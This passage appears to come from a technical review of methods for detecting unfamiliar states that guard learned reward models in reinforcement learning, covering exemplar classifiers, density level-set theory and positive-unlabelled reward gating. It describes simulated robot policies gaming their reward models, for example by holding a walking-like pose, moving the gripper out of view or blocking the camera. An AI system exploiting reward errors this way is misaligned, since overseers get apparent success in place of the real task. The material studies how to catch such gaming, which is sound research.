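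*Exemplar models* avoid artificial outliers altogether. Fu, Co-Reyes and Levine (2017), in *EX2*, developed them to help policies explore, by paying a bonus for reaching states unlike those visited before. To judge how new a state $x^*$ is, they train a classifier to tell it apart from a sample of earlier states. Half of the training examples are copies of $x^*$ and half are earlier states. If a fraction $P(x^*)$ of the earlier states are identical to $x^*$, the ideal classifier's output at $x^*$ is

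$$D(x^*) = \frac{1}{1 + P(x^*)}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad P(x^*) = \frac{1 - D(x^*)}{D(x^*)}$$

If a state makes up a quarter of earlier visits, the classifier outputs 0.8, and the formula gives an estimated probability of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. If a state has never occurred, the classifier outputs 1 and the estimated probability is 0.

Camera images almost never repeat exactly, so a powerful classifier could tell every image from every other, and all of them would seem equally new. Adding random noise to both sets of images that the classifier compares blurs small differences. Fu and colleagues show that the ideal classifier then gives the same answer as a kernel density estimate with the noise distribution as its kernel. For images, they add the noise to a compressed representation that the network learns, because adding it to the pixels would produce images unlike any the camera could record.

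The tests measured how well policies explored using the method. In a first-person 3D maze based on the game Doom, the method scored 0.79. An exploration method based on a generative model scored 0.44, one that groups similar images scored 0.33, and a kernel density estimate scored 0.20. The method was also tested on three Atari games, which have much simpler images. It roughly matched the grouping method on two of them and scored 900 points to 445 on the third, Venture. In a two-dimensional maze, a histogram of visited positions beat every other method.

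The pattern fits the idea that classifiers work better when images are hard to model. However, a better exploration score doesn't mean the estimated densities were more accurate, and the generative models of 2017 were much weaker than later ones.

Engineers could use an exemplar model as a detector for a reward model by replacing the earlier states with the annotated ones. But they would have to train a classifier for every new state, which is far too slow during policy training. Fu and colleagues reduce the computation by using a single network that takes two states as input and compares them. They warn that such a network overfits easily on images. It may learn only to check whether two images are the same, and then every new image gets a high novelty score, even if it shows a familiar situation.

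### Whether the boundary is easier to learn

The theory of *plug-in estimators*, which fit a density and then apply a threshold, gives less support than one might expect to the idea that ignoring most of the density saves data.

Rigollet and Vert (2009), in *Optimal rates for plug-in estimators of density level sets*, proved that a plug-in estimator needs an accurate density only near the threshold. Elsewhere, a rough estimate is enough if it falls on the correct side of the threshold. This is why the mirror-image density on the rail gave good verdicts at a low threshold. So a density model can also benefit when only one level set matters, even though its training loss was not designed for that purpose.

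They also worked out how fast the error falls as the number of examples $n$ grows. They measure the error by the region of disagreement, giving less weight to points where the true density is close to the threshold. For a kernel density estimate in $d$ dimensions, the expected error is at most a constant times

$$n^{-\frac{(1+\gamma)\beta}{2\beta + d}}$$

Here $\beta$ measures how smooth the density is near the threshold, and $\gamma$ is larger when the density crosses the threshold more steeply. If both equal 1, the exponent is $-2/(d+2)$, so halving the error bound takes 2.8 times as many examples in one dimension, 64 times as many in ten, and about $4 \times 10^{19}$ times as many for a vector of 128 numbers, like those from InfoRM.

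Rigollet and Vert also proved a matching lower bound. For densities that meet these conditions, no method, including classifiers, can achieve a better exponent in the worst case.

The belief that direct methods learn faster comes largely from results about ordinary classification. Yang showed in 1999 that, under general assumptions, the error of plug-in classifiers can't fall faster than $1/\sqrt{n}$ and falls more slowly as the dimension grows. Other researchers proved that direct methods reach $1/\sqrt{n}$ in any dimension and sometimes approach $1/n$. Rigollet and Vert object that the two sets of results rest on different assumptions, so the results don't show which approach is better on the same problem. They also point out that Audibert and Tsybakov later proved rates faster than $1/n$ for plug-in classifiers under some conditions.

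Neural networks trained against noise don't escape the effect of dimension either. Zhou, Lau and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Detect Cyber Attacks*, applied the reduction of Steinwart and colleagues to neural networks and proved a bound on how far their error exceeds the minimum. Leaving out logarithmic factors, it is proportional to

$$(n^*)^{-\frac{\alpha(q+1)}{d + \alpha(q+2)}}$$

where $\alpha$ and $q$ play the roles of $\beta$ and $\gamma$, and $n^*$ is the number of annotated or noise examples, whichever is smaller. If $\alpha$ and $q$ are both 1, halving the bound in ten dimensions takes about 90 times as many examples. The figure for the plug-in estimator was 64, but the two bounds have different assumptions, so the gap doesn't mean that the classifier is worse.

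These worst-case results rule out a general argument that a classifier must need less data because it solves a simpler problem. Any advantage must come from how well particular networks learn particular boundaries, which depends heavily on the comparison data. The results don't show which method works better on real images, where the pixels are far from independent and a good network can exploit their structure.

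### Comparison data on only one side

Suppose the annotated states again follow $N(0,1)$, but the comparison data follow $N(3,1)$, a normal distribution centred on 3. With equal weights, the ideal classifier's log odds are

$$\log \frac{D(x)}{1 - D(x)} = -\frac{x^2}{2} + \frac{(x-3)^2}{2} = 4.5 - 3x$$

The classifier accepts every position below 1.5, including −10, which is far from any state anyone has seen. Its output rises as $x$ moves left, from 0.989 at 0, in the middle of the annotated states, to within about $10^{-15}$ of 1 at −10.

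The perfectly trained classifier rates a state at −10 as familiar because it measures familiarity relative to its comparison data. The annotated and comparison data both have tiny densities at −10, but the comparison data's density is far smaller, so the state is much more likely to have come from the annotated set. A density model fitted to the annotated states would give −10 an extremely low likelihood.

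Changing the weights moves the boundary to $1.5 - (\log \rho)/3$, but the classifier still accepts everything to the left of it. More annotated states don't fix this either, because even the ideal classifier has this fault.

A better remedy is to add comparison data on the other side. If half of the comparison points came from $N(3,1)$ and half from uniform noise between −15 and 15, the comparison density at −10 would be about 0.017, against about $10^{-22}$ for the annotated states, and the classifier would reject −10 with near certainty. Steinwart and colleagues warn that their proof justifies artificial outliers only when they come from the chosen reference distribution and the classifier has the matching weights. Outliers generated in other ways may perform badly.

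One-sided comparison data could cause the classifier to miss failures during policy training. Engineers might collect images of the failures they know about, such as a gripper knocking the block off the table, and train the classifier to separate them from the annotated images. If the policy then produced a different failure, the classifier might accept it with high confidence.

### Why uniform noise can't fill the space of images

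When each state is a single number, uniform noise surrounds the familiar region. The familiar states occupy 30% of the rail, so about three in ten noise points land among them and many others land just outside. If a state consisted of ten independent positions, each with the same 30% familiar range, only about six noise points in a million would land in the familiar region, and a sample of 100,000 would probably contain at most one of them.

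A grey image of 84 by 84 pixels, with 256 brightness levels, has 7,056 such dimensions. There are more than $10^{16,992}$ possible images, and almost all of them look like television static. These noise images are also alike in their averages, because each average is taken over so many pixels. Their mean brightness nearly always lies between 124 and 131 on a scale from 0 to 255, and their neighbouring pixels differ by about 85 levels on average, whereas most neighbouring pixels in a photograph of a table are similar.

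A classifier can separate camera images from noise perfectly by checking whether neighbouring pixels are similar, without learning anything about grippers or blocks. It would then also accept an image in which the robot arm hides the block, because neighbouring pixels are similar there too. In theory, the classifier could learn to reject such images if it were trained on enough noise to include them, but the amount required is impractically large.

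Zhou and colleagues found a similar problem in far fewer dimensions. They trained a network to separate normal network traffic, described by 119 features, from uniform noise. As they added training data, its accuracy on new noise levelled off at a high value, as the theory predicts, but its accuracy on two of four types of real cyberattack fell. They suggest that the network may have learned what makes traffic look realistic, and real attacks also look realistic.

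A stricter cutoff, which flagged 5% of held-out normal traffic, fixed much of this. Accuracy on all four types of attack then improved with more data. A stricter cutoff works only if the network still tends to score attacks lower than normal traffic, even when it accepts both at the original cutoff.

Adding far more noise made the classifier worse at detecting network attacks. Going from equal amounts of noise and data to 30 times as much noise lowered its average precision from 0.937 to 0.733 for probes, in which an attacker scans a network for weaknesses, and from 0.907 to 0.799 for denial-of-service attacks. Average precision is 1 when every attack ranks as more suspicious than all normal traffic. With equal amounts, the classifier did about as well as an isolation forest, a standard detector that uses no comparison data, which scored 0.923 for probes and 0.942 for denial-of-service attacks.

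### When the two sets barely overlap

Noise and camera images are so different that the classifier gets little information about where to put the boundary. For example, suppose the annotated states follow $N(0,1)$ and the comparison data follow $N(10,1)$, with 10,000 examples of each. The largest annotated value will typically be about 3.9 and the smallest comparison value about 6.1. The ideal boundary is at 5, but any boundary in the gap classifies every training example correctly. Which one the classifier learns depends on its architecture and training procedure.

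The density ratio is even harder to estimate. At 0, the annotated density is about $5 \times 10^{21}$ times the comparison density. Measuring this ratio directly requires comparison examples near 0, but a sample of any practical size contains none. Such a sample therefore cannot be used to distinguish this ratio from a ratio of a million.

Training with the logarithmic loss makes this worse. Once a network separates the two sets, it can lower its loss further by making every output more extreme. How close the outputs get to 0 and 1 depends on how long training lasts and on any penalty for large weights. Near these extremes, small differences in output have large effects on the estimated density. For example, moving from 0.99 to 0.9999 raises the odds from 99 to 9,999, which multiplies the estimated density ratio by about a hundred.

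The classifier's verdicts may still be right for states close to either set, but its outputs no longer provide a reliable graded score. The ratio is easier to estimate when the comparison data are closer to the annotated states. With $N(3,1)$ as the comparison distribution, about 6.7% of each set falls on the wrong side of the boundary, and these examples determine its position well. This classifier still accepts −10, so good comparison data must surround the annotated states as well as lie close to them.

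### Natural images as outliers

Real photographs are much more informative outliers than one might expect. In *Rethinking Assumptions in Deep Anomaly Detection*, Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2021) trained a standard binary classifier to separate one class of images, such as dogs, from a varied collection of other photographs. They then tested whether it could separate new images of that class from images of classes it had not seen in training.

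On the ten classes of CIFAR-10, the classifier's average AUROC was 0.961. The best method that didn't use outliers reached 0.901, and another, which learns to map familiar images close to a single point, reached 0.648. On 30 classes from ImageNet, a large collection of more detailed photographs, the classifier reached 0.977, compared with 0.857 for the previous best method, which had also used outliers.

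The classifier needed few training outliers. On ImageNet, 64 outlier photographs were enough to beat the earlier methods, and on CIFAR-10, 128 made it competitive with the best methods that used no outliers. Training outliers from a single class that was absent from the test outliers still gave surprisingly good results, although more variety generally helped.

The 64 ImageNet outliers can't come close to surrounding the familiar class in pixel space. But Ruff and colleagues propose that each photograph provides many useful examples at once, because it contains structure at several scales, from fine textures to whole objects. To test this, they blurred the outliers, which removes the fine detail. Even slight blurring caused a steep drop in AUROC, probably because the classifier could then recognise outliers by their blur, which doesn't help with the sharp images in the test. Uniform noise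 offers a similar shortcut, since it has plenty of fine variation but no larger structure.

They also tried a classifier with a bounded accepted region. A standard network turns the image into a vector and then splits the space of vectors in two with a flat boundary, so it can accept vectors arbitrarily far from any familiar one. This is the same fault that made the $N(3,1)$ classifier accept −10. Their *hypersphere classifier* computes its output from the distance to a fixed centre:

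$$D(x) = \exp\!\big(-\lVert \phi(x) \rVert^2\big)$$

where $\phi(x)$ is the vector that the network computes from the image. The classifier accepts only images whose vectors lie close to zero. With many outliers, it did about as well as the standard classifier, scoring 0.959 on CIFAR-10 and 0.973 on ImageNet. It did better when outliers were very few or heavily blurred, and on small images of handwritten digits. The bounded region therefore seems to compensate for poor comparison data, though the network could still map an unfamiliar image to a vector near zero.

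These tests are easier than detecting reward delusions. The training and test outliers were all ordinary photographs, usually of a different kind of object from the familiar class. Ruff and colleagues don't present the classifier as a general solution, and they recommend harder tests, such as finding small defects in manufactured products.

For the robot arm, random photographs would usually be too easy to distinguish from the annotated images. The annotated images all show the same table from the same camera, so a classifier could reject photographs of dogs and cars by checking for the table. It would then accept an image in which the arm hides the block. The comparison data need to include images from the same camera in situations that the annotators haven't covered. The agent's experience includes many such images, but they are unlabelled and mixed with images of familiar states.

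## Training the classifier on agent experience: positive-unlabelled reward learning

Xu and Denil take their comparison data from the policy's own training run. The states the policy visits go into a *replay buffer*, a store of past experience that the training algorithm samples from. If the policy learns to hide the block behind the arm, images of the hidden block soon fill the buffer, so engineers don't have to anticipate that failure.

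Xu and Denil set the density model aside because modelling high-dimensional data "remains an extremely hard problem". Their experiments included no density model, so the results can't show that a classifier works better than one.

### Why agent experience can't simply count as negative

The simplest way to train the classifier is to label annotated states 1 and agent states 0. But many of the agent's states closely resemble annotated ones, and the reward model scores them correctly. An image of the gripper closing on the block would be labelled 1 if it came from the annotated set and 0 if it came from the agent. A large network can fit both labels by picking up an irrelevant difference between the two sets, or by memorising the annotated images. The classifier then rejects nearly everything the agent does, including what the agent does well.

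Researchers had already met this problem in *adversarial imitation learning*, which trains a policy to copy an expert. The best-known version, Ho and Ermon's generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), uses a discriminator instead of a reward model. The discriminator learns to tell the expert's demonstrations from the agent's attempts, and the agent earns reward for states that the discriminator classifies as the expert's. At first the agent fails, so success at the task separates the two sets. *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2019) explains that once the agent starts to succeed, the discriminator must rely increasingly on irrelevant features. *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance* (2023) adds that the policy may then settle in states that don't correspond to any meaningful behaviour.

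Xu and Denil observed this overfitting directly while training a simulated arm to lift an object. Throughout training, the GAIL discriminator correctly classified the demonstrations it had been trained on, but it correctly classified fewer and fewer held-out demonstrations by the same expert, which means it was memorising its training examples.

To fix this, they treat agent experience as an unlabelled mixture. For imitation, the mixture contains successes and failures, and for a reward model, it contains states where the predicted reward is reliable and states where it is not. The annotated states serve as examples of reliable ones because the reward model's training error on them is low. Training a classifier from positive examples and an unlabelled mixture is called *positive-unlabelled learning*.

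### Computing the loss without negative examples

Let $p_s$ be the density of annotated states and $p_\pi$ the density of agent experience. The method assumes that a share $\eta$ of agent experience is distributed like the annotated states, and that the rest consists of unreliable states with some unknown density $p_n$:

$$p_\pi(x) = \eta\, p_s(x) + (1-\eta)\, p_n(x)$$

The share $\eta$ is the *class prior*. If engineers had a sample of unreliable states, they could train a classifier $D$ by minimising

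$$R = \eta\, \mathbb{E}_s[-\log D(x)] + (1-\eta)\, \mathbb{E}_n[-\log(1-D(x))]$$

where $\mathbb{E}_s$ and $\mathbb{E}_n$ are averages over reliable and unreliable states. The first term penalises rejecting reliable states, and the second penalises accepting unreliable ones. Nobody has a sample from $p_n$, but the mixture equation gives $(1-\eta)\,p_n = p_\pi - \eta\, p_s$. The second term therefore equals

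$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[-\log(1-D(x))] - \eta\, \mathbb{E}_s[-\log(1-D(x))]$$

Engineers have the data to compute both of these averages. Suppose 40% of agent states are reliable ($\eta = 0.4$), and a classifier accepts 45% of agent states and 90% of annotated states. The classifier also accepts 90% of the reliable agent states, which accounts for 36 of the 45 percentage points. The remaining 9 points must be unreliable states that it accepts by mistake, though the calculation doesn't identify which states these are.

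### Keeping the estimate above zero

The rearranged term is an average penalty, so its true value can't be negative, but an estimate from a limited sample can be, and training will push a flexible network towards such estimates. Suppose $\eta$ is 0.5 and a network has memorised the annotated images, so that it outputs 0.99 for all of them and 0.01 for every agent state. The estimate is then $0.01 - 0.5 \times 4.61 = -2.29$. As the output for the annotated images approaches 1, the estimate falls without limit.

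Kiryo, Niu and colleagues (2017), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator*, identified this as a likely cause of overfitting and proposed to stop the estimate from falling below zero. Xu and Denil train their classifier with this version of the loss:

$$\tilde{R} = \eta\, \hat{\mathbb{E}}_s[-\log D] + \max\Big(-\beta,\; \hat{\mathbb{E}}_\pi[-\log(1-D)] - \eta\, \hat{\mathbb{E}}_s[-\log(1-D)]\Big)$$

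The hats mark averages over samples. The constant $\beta \ge 0$ allows for some noise, because each training step uses only a small batch of examples. With $\beta = 0$, the memorising network has a loss of about 0.005 instead of −2.29. A network that also outputs 0.99 for half of the agent states has a loss of about 0.010, so memorising no longer lowers the loss by much.

For each batch, the training algorithm computes the difference inside the maximum. If the difference is at least $-\beta$, the algorithm takes an ordinary step to reduce the whole loss. If it is lower, the algorithm takes a step that raises the difference, which makes the network accept more agent states or become less confident about annotated ones. Kiryo and colleagues' version of this rule is the one to implement, because Xu and Denil's printed pseudocode gives the same update for both cases. Xu and Denil also swap the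 two datasets when they write out the loss for the imitation version.

Kiryo and colleagues tested the lower limit by training a network to separate even from odd handwritten digits, using 100 labelled even digits and 59,900 unlabelled digits. Without the limit, the training loss fell below zero while the loss on new digits rose. The network trained with the limit ended with a lower loss on new digits than an ordinary classifier trained on 100 even and 50 odd digits. *Focused PU learning from imbalanced data* (2026), for example, still uses the limit.

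### The reward gate

While the policy trains, the reward it receives is

$$\hat{r}(s) = \begin{cases} r_\phi(s) & \text{if } D(s) > 0.5 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

This gate only makes sense if predicted rewards are never negative, a condition that Xu and Denil state. Suppose a robot receives a reward of -0.01 at every step until the block is in place, and -1 for knocking it off the table. Zero is then better than nearly any reward the robot can get by attempting the task, so the gate would give it an incentive to produce unfamiliar images, for instance by blocking the camera. If all episodes have the same length, engineers can avoid this by adding a constant to every reward before applying the gate. Adding the constant doesn't change which policy is best.

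### Which states the ideal classifier accepts

With unlimited data and no lower limit, the best output at each point $x$ minimises

$$\eta\, p_s(x)\,[-\log D] + \big(p_\pi(x) - \eta\, p_s(x)\big)[-\log(1-D)]$$

The two weights add up to $p_\pi(x)$, so the ideal output is the first weight's share of the total:

$$D^*(x) = \frac{\eta\, p_s(x)}{p_\pi(x)}$$

Where this ratio exceeds 1, the output simply goes to 1. The gate accepts a state when $D^*(x)$ exceeds 0.5, which means

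$$\frac{p_s(x)}{p_\pi(x)} > \frac{1}{2\eta}$$

In the terms of Steinwart and colleagues, agent experience is the reference distribution and the required ratio $\rho$ is $1/(2\eta)$. This ratio is 2 for $\eta = 0.25$, 1 for $\eta = 0.5$ and about 0.71 for $\eta = 0.7$.

Xu and Denil describe the classifier's target as the support of the reliable predictions. The support depends only on the annotated states, but the ideal classifier's boundary also depends on how often the agent visits each state, so it moves with the policy. On the rail, the annotated states lie between 2 and 5 and are densest at 3. Suppose an untrained policy visits all positions equally, with density 0.1. With $\eta = 0.5$, the ideal classifier accepts positions from about 2.2 to 4.7. The policy then learns to stay near the block, until half of the buffer comes from positions between 4 and 5 and the other half is spread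 evenly. The agent's density between 4 and 5 is now 0.55, while the annotated density there is at most 0.33, so the ideal classifier rejects positions between 4 and 4.7 that it used to accept.

The classifier now rejects every position between 4 and 5. Annotators labelled this stretch and the predicted reward is correct there, but the gate sets the reward to zero just as the policy learns to reach it. Even setting $\eta$ to its maximum of 1 would extend the accepted region only to about 4.2. The classifier rejects the delusion at 9 throughout, because the annotated density there is zero.

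A policy whose experience matched the annotated states perfectly would cause a different problem, because the density ratio would be 1 everywhere and the ideal output would be $\eta$ for every state. The gate would then accept every state if $\eta$ were 0.7 and none if it were 0.5.

### Why the advantage must come from limited data

At $\eta = 0.5$, the gate accepts a state when $p_s(x) > p_\pi(x)$. An ordinary classifier that treats agent experience as negative and weights the two sets equally has the same boundary. With unlimited data and a class prior that fits the mixture equation, the two methods would therefore accept the same states. If one works better in practice, it must be because of how networks behave when they train on limited data.

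A result from Kiryo and colleagues suggests that the lower limit is responsible. When a loss function's penalties for the two possible labels always add up to 1, the positive-unlabelled formula without the limit reduces to ordinary weighted classification, even on a small sample. The logarithmic loss that Xu and Denil use doesn't have this property, but their version without the limit did no better than the other baselines on the lifting task.

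The limit can also leave the verdicts undetermined. On the rail, the mixture equation requires $\eta\, p_s$ to be at most $p_\pi$ everywhere, so $\eta$ can be at most 0.15 for the untrained policy. Suppose engineers set $\eta$ to 0.5 anyway and use a loss that counts wrong verdicts. Any classifier that accepts every annotated state and no more than half of the agent's states then has a loss of zero. One such classifier accepts only positions 2 to 5, which make up 30% of the agent's states. Another accepts 2 to 7, and a third accepts 2 to 5 and 8 to 10, including the delusion at 9.

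In such cases, the outcome depends on which states the network treats as similar. Xu and Denil acknowledge that the method encourages the classifier to accept some proportion of agent states but doesn't specify which ones. This may work well with images, because convolutional networks often treat images of similar situations alike, but the loss doesn't guarantee that they will.

### The experiments

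Xu and Denil tested the gate on three simulated tasks. In *walker*, a two-legged figure earns reward for moving forward and holding its body upright. In *lifting*, a robot arm picks up a toy banana from a tray that also holds three blocks. In *stacking*, the same arm puts a red block on a blue one. The reward models and classifiers received only camera images, which were 64 by 64 pixels in the two arm tasks. The policies received exact measurements, such as joint positions, so that differences in performance would reflect the rewards rather than the policies' ability to interpret images.

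The reward labels came from the simulator. The researchers trained an expert policy on the true reward and recorded attempts from every stage of its training, from random movement to mastery. They used 50 recorded attempts each for walker and lifting, and 200 for stacking. An arm attempt lasts 400 steps, so the lifting reward model had about 20,000 labelled states. These were far more varied than the states in successful demonstrations alone.

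They compared five ways of computing the reward:

- **Plain:** the reward model alone.
- **Ensemble:** the lowest prediction from several reward models with different starting weights.
- **Positive-negative:** a reward model with a gate whose classifier treats agent experience as negative.
- **Positive-unlabelled:** the same gate, trained with the mixture formula but without the lower limit.
- **Non-negative:** the full method.

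All the classifiers were trained on randomly cropped, flipped and recoloured images, which makes the images harder to memorise. The paper reports the results as learning curves, each averaged over five runs.

On walker, all three gated methods did well. The policy trained on the plain reward model stopped improving early. The policy trained on the ensemble's lowest prediction did better at first but soon got worse. The researchers attribute this to states where every model in the ensemble was unreliable, so even the lowest prediction could be too high.

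On lifting, the non-negative method roughly matched a policy trained on the true reward, and the other four methods all did worse, by similar amounts. With the positive-negative gate, performance rose and then slowly declined. On stacking, the positive-negative and non-negative policies improved similarly at first, but then the positive-negative policy stalled and got worse, while the non-negative policy reached optimal performance. The declines with the positive-negative gate are what we would expect if the classifier increasingly rejects good behaviour as the agent comes to resemble the annotated examples.

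Errors on the lifting task support this explanation. The plain reward model predicted far too much reward, and the positive-negative version predicted far too little. The non-negative method had the smallest errors and the best-performing policy when $\eta$ was 0.5. The researchers also used 0.5 for walker, but used 0.7 for stacking.

The way Xu and Denil chose $\eta$ weakens the result somewhat. They searched over possible values, and they say the best value depends on the task and the data. In a simulator, researchers can compare values by the true reward earned by the policies trained with them. Someone who needs a learned reward because no true reward is available would have to have people judge the finished policies instead.

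### What the gate caught

The paper illustrates three cases in which a policy exploited the plain reward model:

- The walker held a pose that looked like walking without moving. The full method gave zero reward once it had stopped.
- The lifting arm moved its gripper out of the camera's view and dropped the banana, and the plain model kept predicting high reward. The full method cut the reward as soon as the gripper left the view.
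- The stacking arm blocked the camera's view of all the objects. The full method detected this too.

Since the policies had exact measurements, they could learn to exploit the cameras' blind spots without seeing any images. The cases show that the gate can catch the kind of delusion it was designed for. But the researchers picked the cases as illustrations and don't say how many delusions the gate missed or how often it cut a correct reward.

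### A tray with different blocks

In another lifting test, the annotated images showed 5 cm cubes beside the banana, but the policy trained with 4 by 4 by 8 cm blocks. Every agent image therefore differed from every annotated image in a way unrelated to lifting. The non-negative method still performed near-optimally and did better than the positive-negative gate. The imitation version also did better than GAIL.

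This robustness is useful, but the full method must have achieved it by accepting many unfamiliar images, not by detecting them accurately. None of the agent's images could have come from the annotated distribution, so an ideal classifier of the density ratio would have rejected them all and left the policy with no reward. The predicted reward remained useful because the banana was the same. If the banana had changed, accepting unfamiliar images might have let wrong rewards through.

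In the imitation tests, the non-negative version came close to the expert on lifting and learned faster than GAIL. On stacking, it did much better than GAIL but fell short of the expert. Its discriminator accepted all the demonstrations, including held-out ones, and rejected held-out failures. It also accepted a growing share of the agent's attempts as the policy improved, ending near the chosen $\eta$ of 0.5. Xu and Denil regard this final share as correct, but training with the lower limit tends to push the share towards $\eta$, so the match is weak evidence that half of the attempts were successes.

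### Why the data can't reveal the class prior

Estimating $\eta$ from the data would be better than searching for it, and Xu and Denil suggest this as future work. Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2010), in *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection*, study the same mixture, with one sample of familiar examples and one unlabelled sample of both familiar and novel examples. They explain why $\eta$ cannot be estimated without a further assumption, even if the densities of both samples are known exactly.

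Suppose that 40% of agent experience is distributed like the annotated states, so that $p_\pi = 0.4\,p_s + 0.6\,p_n$. The same density can also be written as

$$p_\pi = 0.1\, p_s + 0.9\, p_n', \qquad p_n' = \frac{0.6\, p_n + 0.3\, p_s}{0.9}$$

In this version, only 10% of agent experience is reliable, and a third of the unreliable states have the same distribution as the annotated ones. Both versions predict the same data, so no amount of data can distinguish them.

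The data do set a maximum. As *Mixture Proportion Estimation Beyond Irreducibility* (2023) sets out, the largest share consistent with the two densities is the smallest value of the ratio between them:

$$\eta_{\max} = \inf_{x:\, p_s(x) > 0} \frac{p_\pi(x)}{p_s(x)}$$

Blanchard and colleagues assume that the novel distribution contains no portion of the familiar one, which makes the true share equal to this maximum. Under this assumption, their estimate converges to the true share as the samples grow, but they prove that no method can guarantee any particular rate of convergence. Finite samples can provide a confident upper bound on $\eta$, but generally not a lower bound.

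For a reward model, even the maximum, $\eta_{\max}$, may underestimate the fraction of the agent's states where the reward is reliable. When the untrained policy visits the whole rail equally, 30% of its states lie between 2 and 5, where annotators provided labels. But $\eta_{\max}$ is only 0.15, because position 3 is much less common among the agent's states than in the annotated data. The mixture equation requires the agent's reliable states to have the same distribution as the annotated states, and nothing ensures that a policy visits them in those proportions.

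When the policy later concentrates near the block, $\eta_{\max}$ falls to 0.075 because the agent visits position 3 even less. Xu and Denil expect $\eta$ to rise as the policy improves, since more of its attempts succeed. This can happen in imitation learning, where the agent learns to match the expert. But if the annotated states come from all stages of training, a good policy may stop visiting most of them, and the estimate would then fall as the policy improved.

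In practice, $\eta$ seems to partly control how strongly training resists overfitting. Kiryo and colleagues tested their method on four standard datasets with class priors between 0.8 and 1.2 times the true value. Setting the prior too low did more harm than setting it too high, and on small photographs 1.2 times the true value gave the best result. They suggest that a higher prior makes the lower limit take effect more often. This would explain why $\eta = 0.5$ can work well for a robot even if it is a poor estimate of any real proportion.

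### A cutoff that doesn't need the class prior

Blanchard and colleagues also show that a detector can do without $\eta$. Dividing the mixture equation by $p_s$ gives

$$\frac{p_\pi(x)}{p_s(x)} = \eta + (1-\eta)\,\frac{p_n(x)}{p_s(x)}$$

The left side increases with $p_n/p_s$, the ratio that best separates unreliable from reliable states, so either ratio ranks states in the same order for any $\eta$ below 1. Engineers therefore don't need to know how much of the agent's experience is reliable. They can train an ordinary classifier to separate annotated states from agent states, then choose the cutoff that flags, say, 1% of held-out annotated states.

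On the rail, this would largely solve the problem of the moving boundary. After the policy has concentrated near the block, a 1% false-alarm rate gives an accepted region from about 2.0 to 4.8, which still excludes the delusion at 9. The gate with $\eta = 0.5$ stops at 4. Xu and Denil kept the cutoff at 0.5 and did not try this alternative. It might have fixed the positive-negative gate, whose classifier probably gave low outputs to new images that resembled the annotated ones. But no cutoff would help if the network had memorised its examples so thoroughly that it no longer ranked new images sensibly.

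A classifier trained on agent experience can detect some problems that a density model can't. Blanchard and colleagues point out that a density threshold is the best possible test only if novel examples are spread evenly over the familiar region. A classifier trained on the actual mixture of familiar and novel examples can detect novel ones even where familiar ones are common, provided there are enough novel ones to raise the density noticeably. In policy training, such a classifier could detect that the agent returns to one ordinary-looking state far too often, whereas a density model of the annotated states would rate that state as familiar however often it occurred. But a good policy also returns to its best states very often, so frequency alone doesn't show whether the agent is exploiting an error in the reward function or reaching the goal.

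### Later tests and related methods

The largest independent test of Xu and Denil's loss was in imitation learning, not in the reward gate. *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (Orsini, Raichuk et al., 2021) tested over 50 design choices by training more than 500,000 agents on ten simulated control tasks. One choice was how to keep the discriminator from overfitting, and the options included Xu and Denil's loss. *Spectral normalisation*, which limits how sharply a network's output can change with its input, worked best overall. Standard techniques such as randomly switching off parts of the network did almost as well. On the four easiest tasks, no such measure was needed.

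Xu and Denil's loss beat spectral normalisation on the two tasks with human demonstrations, opening a door and hammering a nail. It was also more sensitive to the learning rate than most alternatives, and it did best when the discriminator learned very slowly. An $\eta$ of 0.7 worked well on most tasks. The discriminators received lists of measurements, not images, so the study doesn't show how the method compares on camera input, which contains far more irrelevant detail. Still, the results suggest that simpler ways of restraining the classifier may provide much of the benefit.

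Żołna, Novikov and colleagues (2020) applied the idea to recorded data in *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience*. They trained a classifier to separate a few demonstrations from a large store of unlabelled robot episodes, then used its output as the reward for training a policy on the recordings alone. They set $\eta$ to 0.5 for every task. On nine control tasks, they counted the top 20% of episodes as successes and used about a tenth of those as demonstrations, so only about 18% of the unlabelled episodes were successes. The method still matched or beat directly copying the data on eight of the nine.

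They also compared several rewards on four tasks with a simulated arm. The table gives returns for two of these tasks, sliding an object and stacking a banana, averaged over three runs each.

| Reward | Slide | Stack banana |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for demonstrations, 0 for everything else | 58 | 208 |
| Classifier with unlabelled states as negative | 173 | 232 |
| Positive-unlabelled classifier | 214 | 257 |
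| Classifier constrained on early images | 224 | 178 |
| True reward | 312 | 300 |

The top row shows what happens if a classifier memorises the demonstrations completely. The constrained classifier comes from *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*. Its training discourages it from using the first ten images of an episode, before anything relevant to the task has happened, to distinguish demonstrations from other episodes. It did slightly better than the positive-unlabelled classifier on sliding but much worse on stacking.

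The loss that Żołna and colleagues published has no lower limit, so the gain over the ordinary classifier suggests that the mixture formula can help without such a limit. They used other safeguards against memorising, including training the classifier on only half of the unlabelled episodes. Their policy also couldn't visit new states during training, so the experiment provides little evidence about reward delusions.

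Positive-unlabelled learning can also be used without rewards. *Improving Behavioural Cloning with Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2023) starts from a few good robot demonstrations, repeatedly searches a mixed collection for similar episodes, and trains a policy to copy the episodes it finds.

A recent reward model for robots takes a different approach to unfamiliar states. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stage-Transition Dense Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning*, divide a task into stages, such as approaching, grasping and placing. The robot earns reward for the stage it has reached and for progress within that stage. Two detectors guard these rewards, and neither learns from the agent's experience during policy training:

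- An autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them, checks recent images. If the reconstruction error is too high, the system resets the stage to the beginning.
- A Mahalanobis distance measures how far the current image's features lie from those of expert demonstrations. As the distance grows, the system relies less on the predicted progress and more on the progress recorded for similar expert images. Beyond a threshold, it sets the progress reward to zero.

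The second detector resembles the density model that Xu and Denil set aside, but it uses compressed features instead of pixels. The whole system did better than two other image-based rewards on all 14 simulated tasks. But Yang and colleagues didn't test the system without the two detectors or compare the detectors with a classifier trained on agent experience.

They did remove a third safeguard, a small network that checks whether the gripper is holding the object before the reward moves on to the next stage. Without it, the robot often carried on with an empty gripper or dropped the object on the way. Because this network checks for one known mistake, it can catch a failed grasp even when the image as a whole looks familiar.

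## Why the likelihood of an image is a poor test of familiarity

A density model of camera images may be inaccurate because it was trained on too few annotated images. More data would fix this, but even a model that estimates the density accurately may give high likelihoods to images unlike any it was trained on.

### How many examples a density needs

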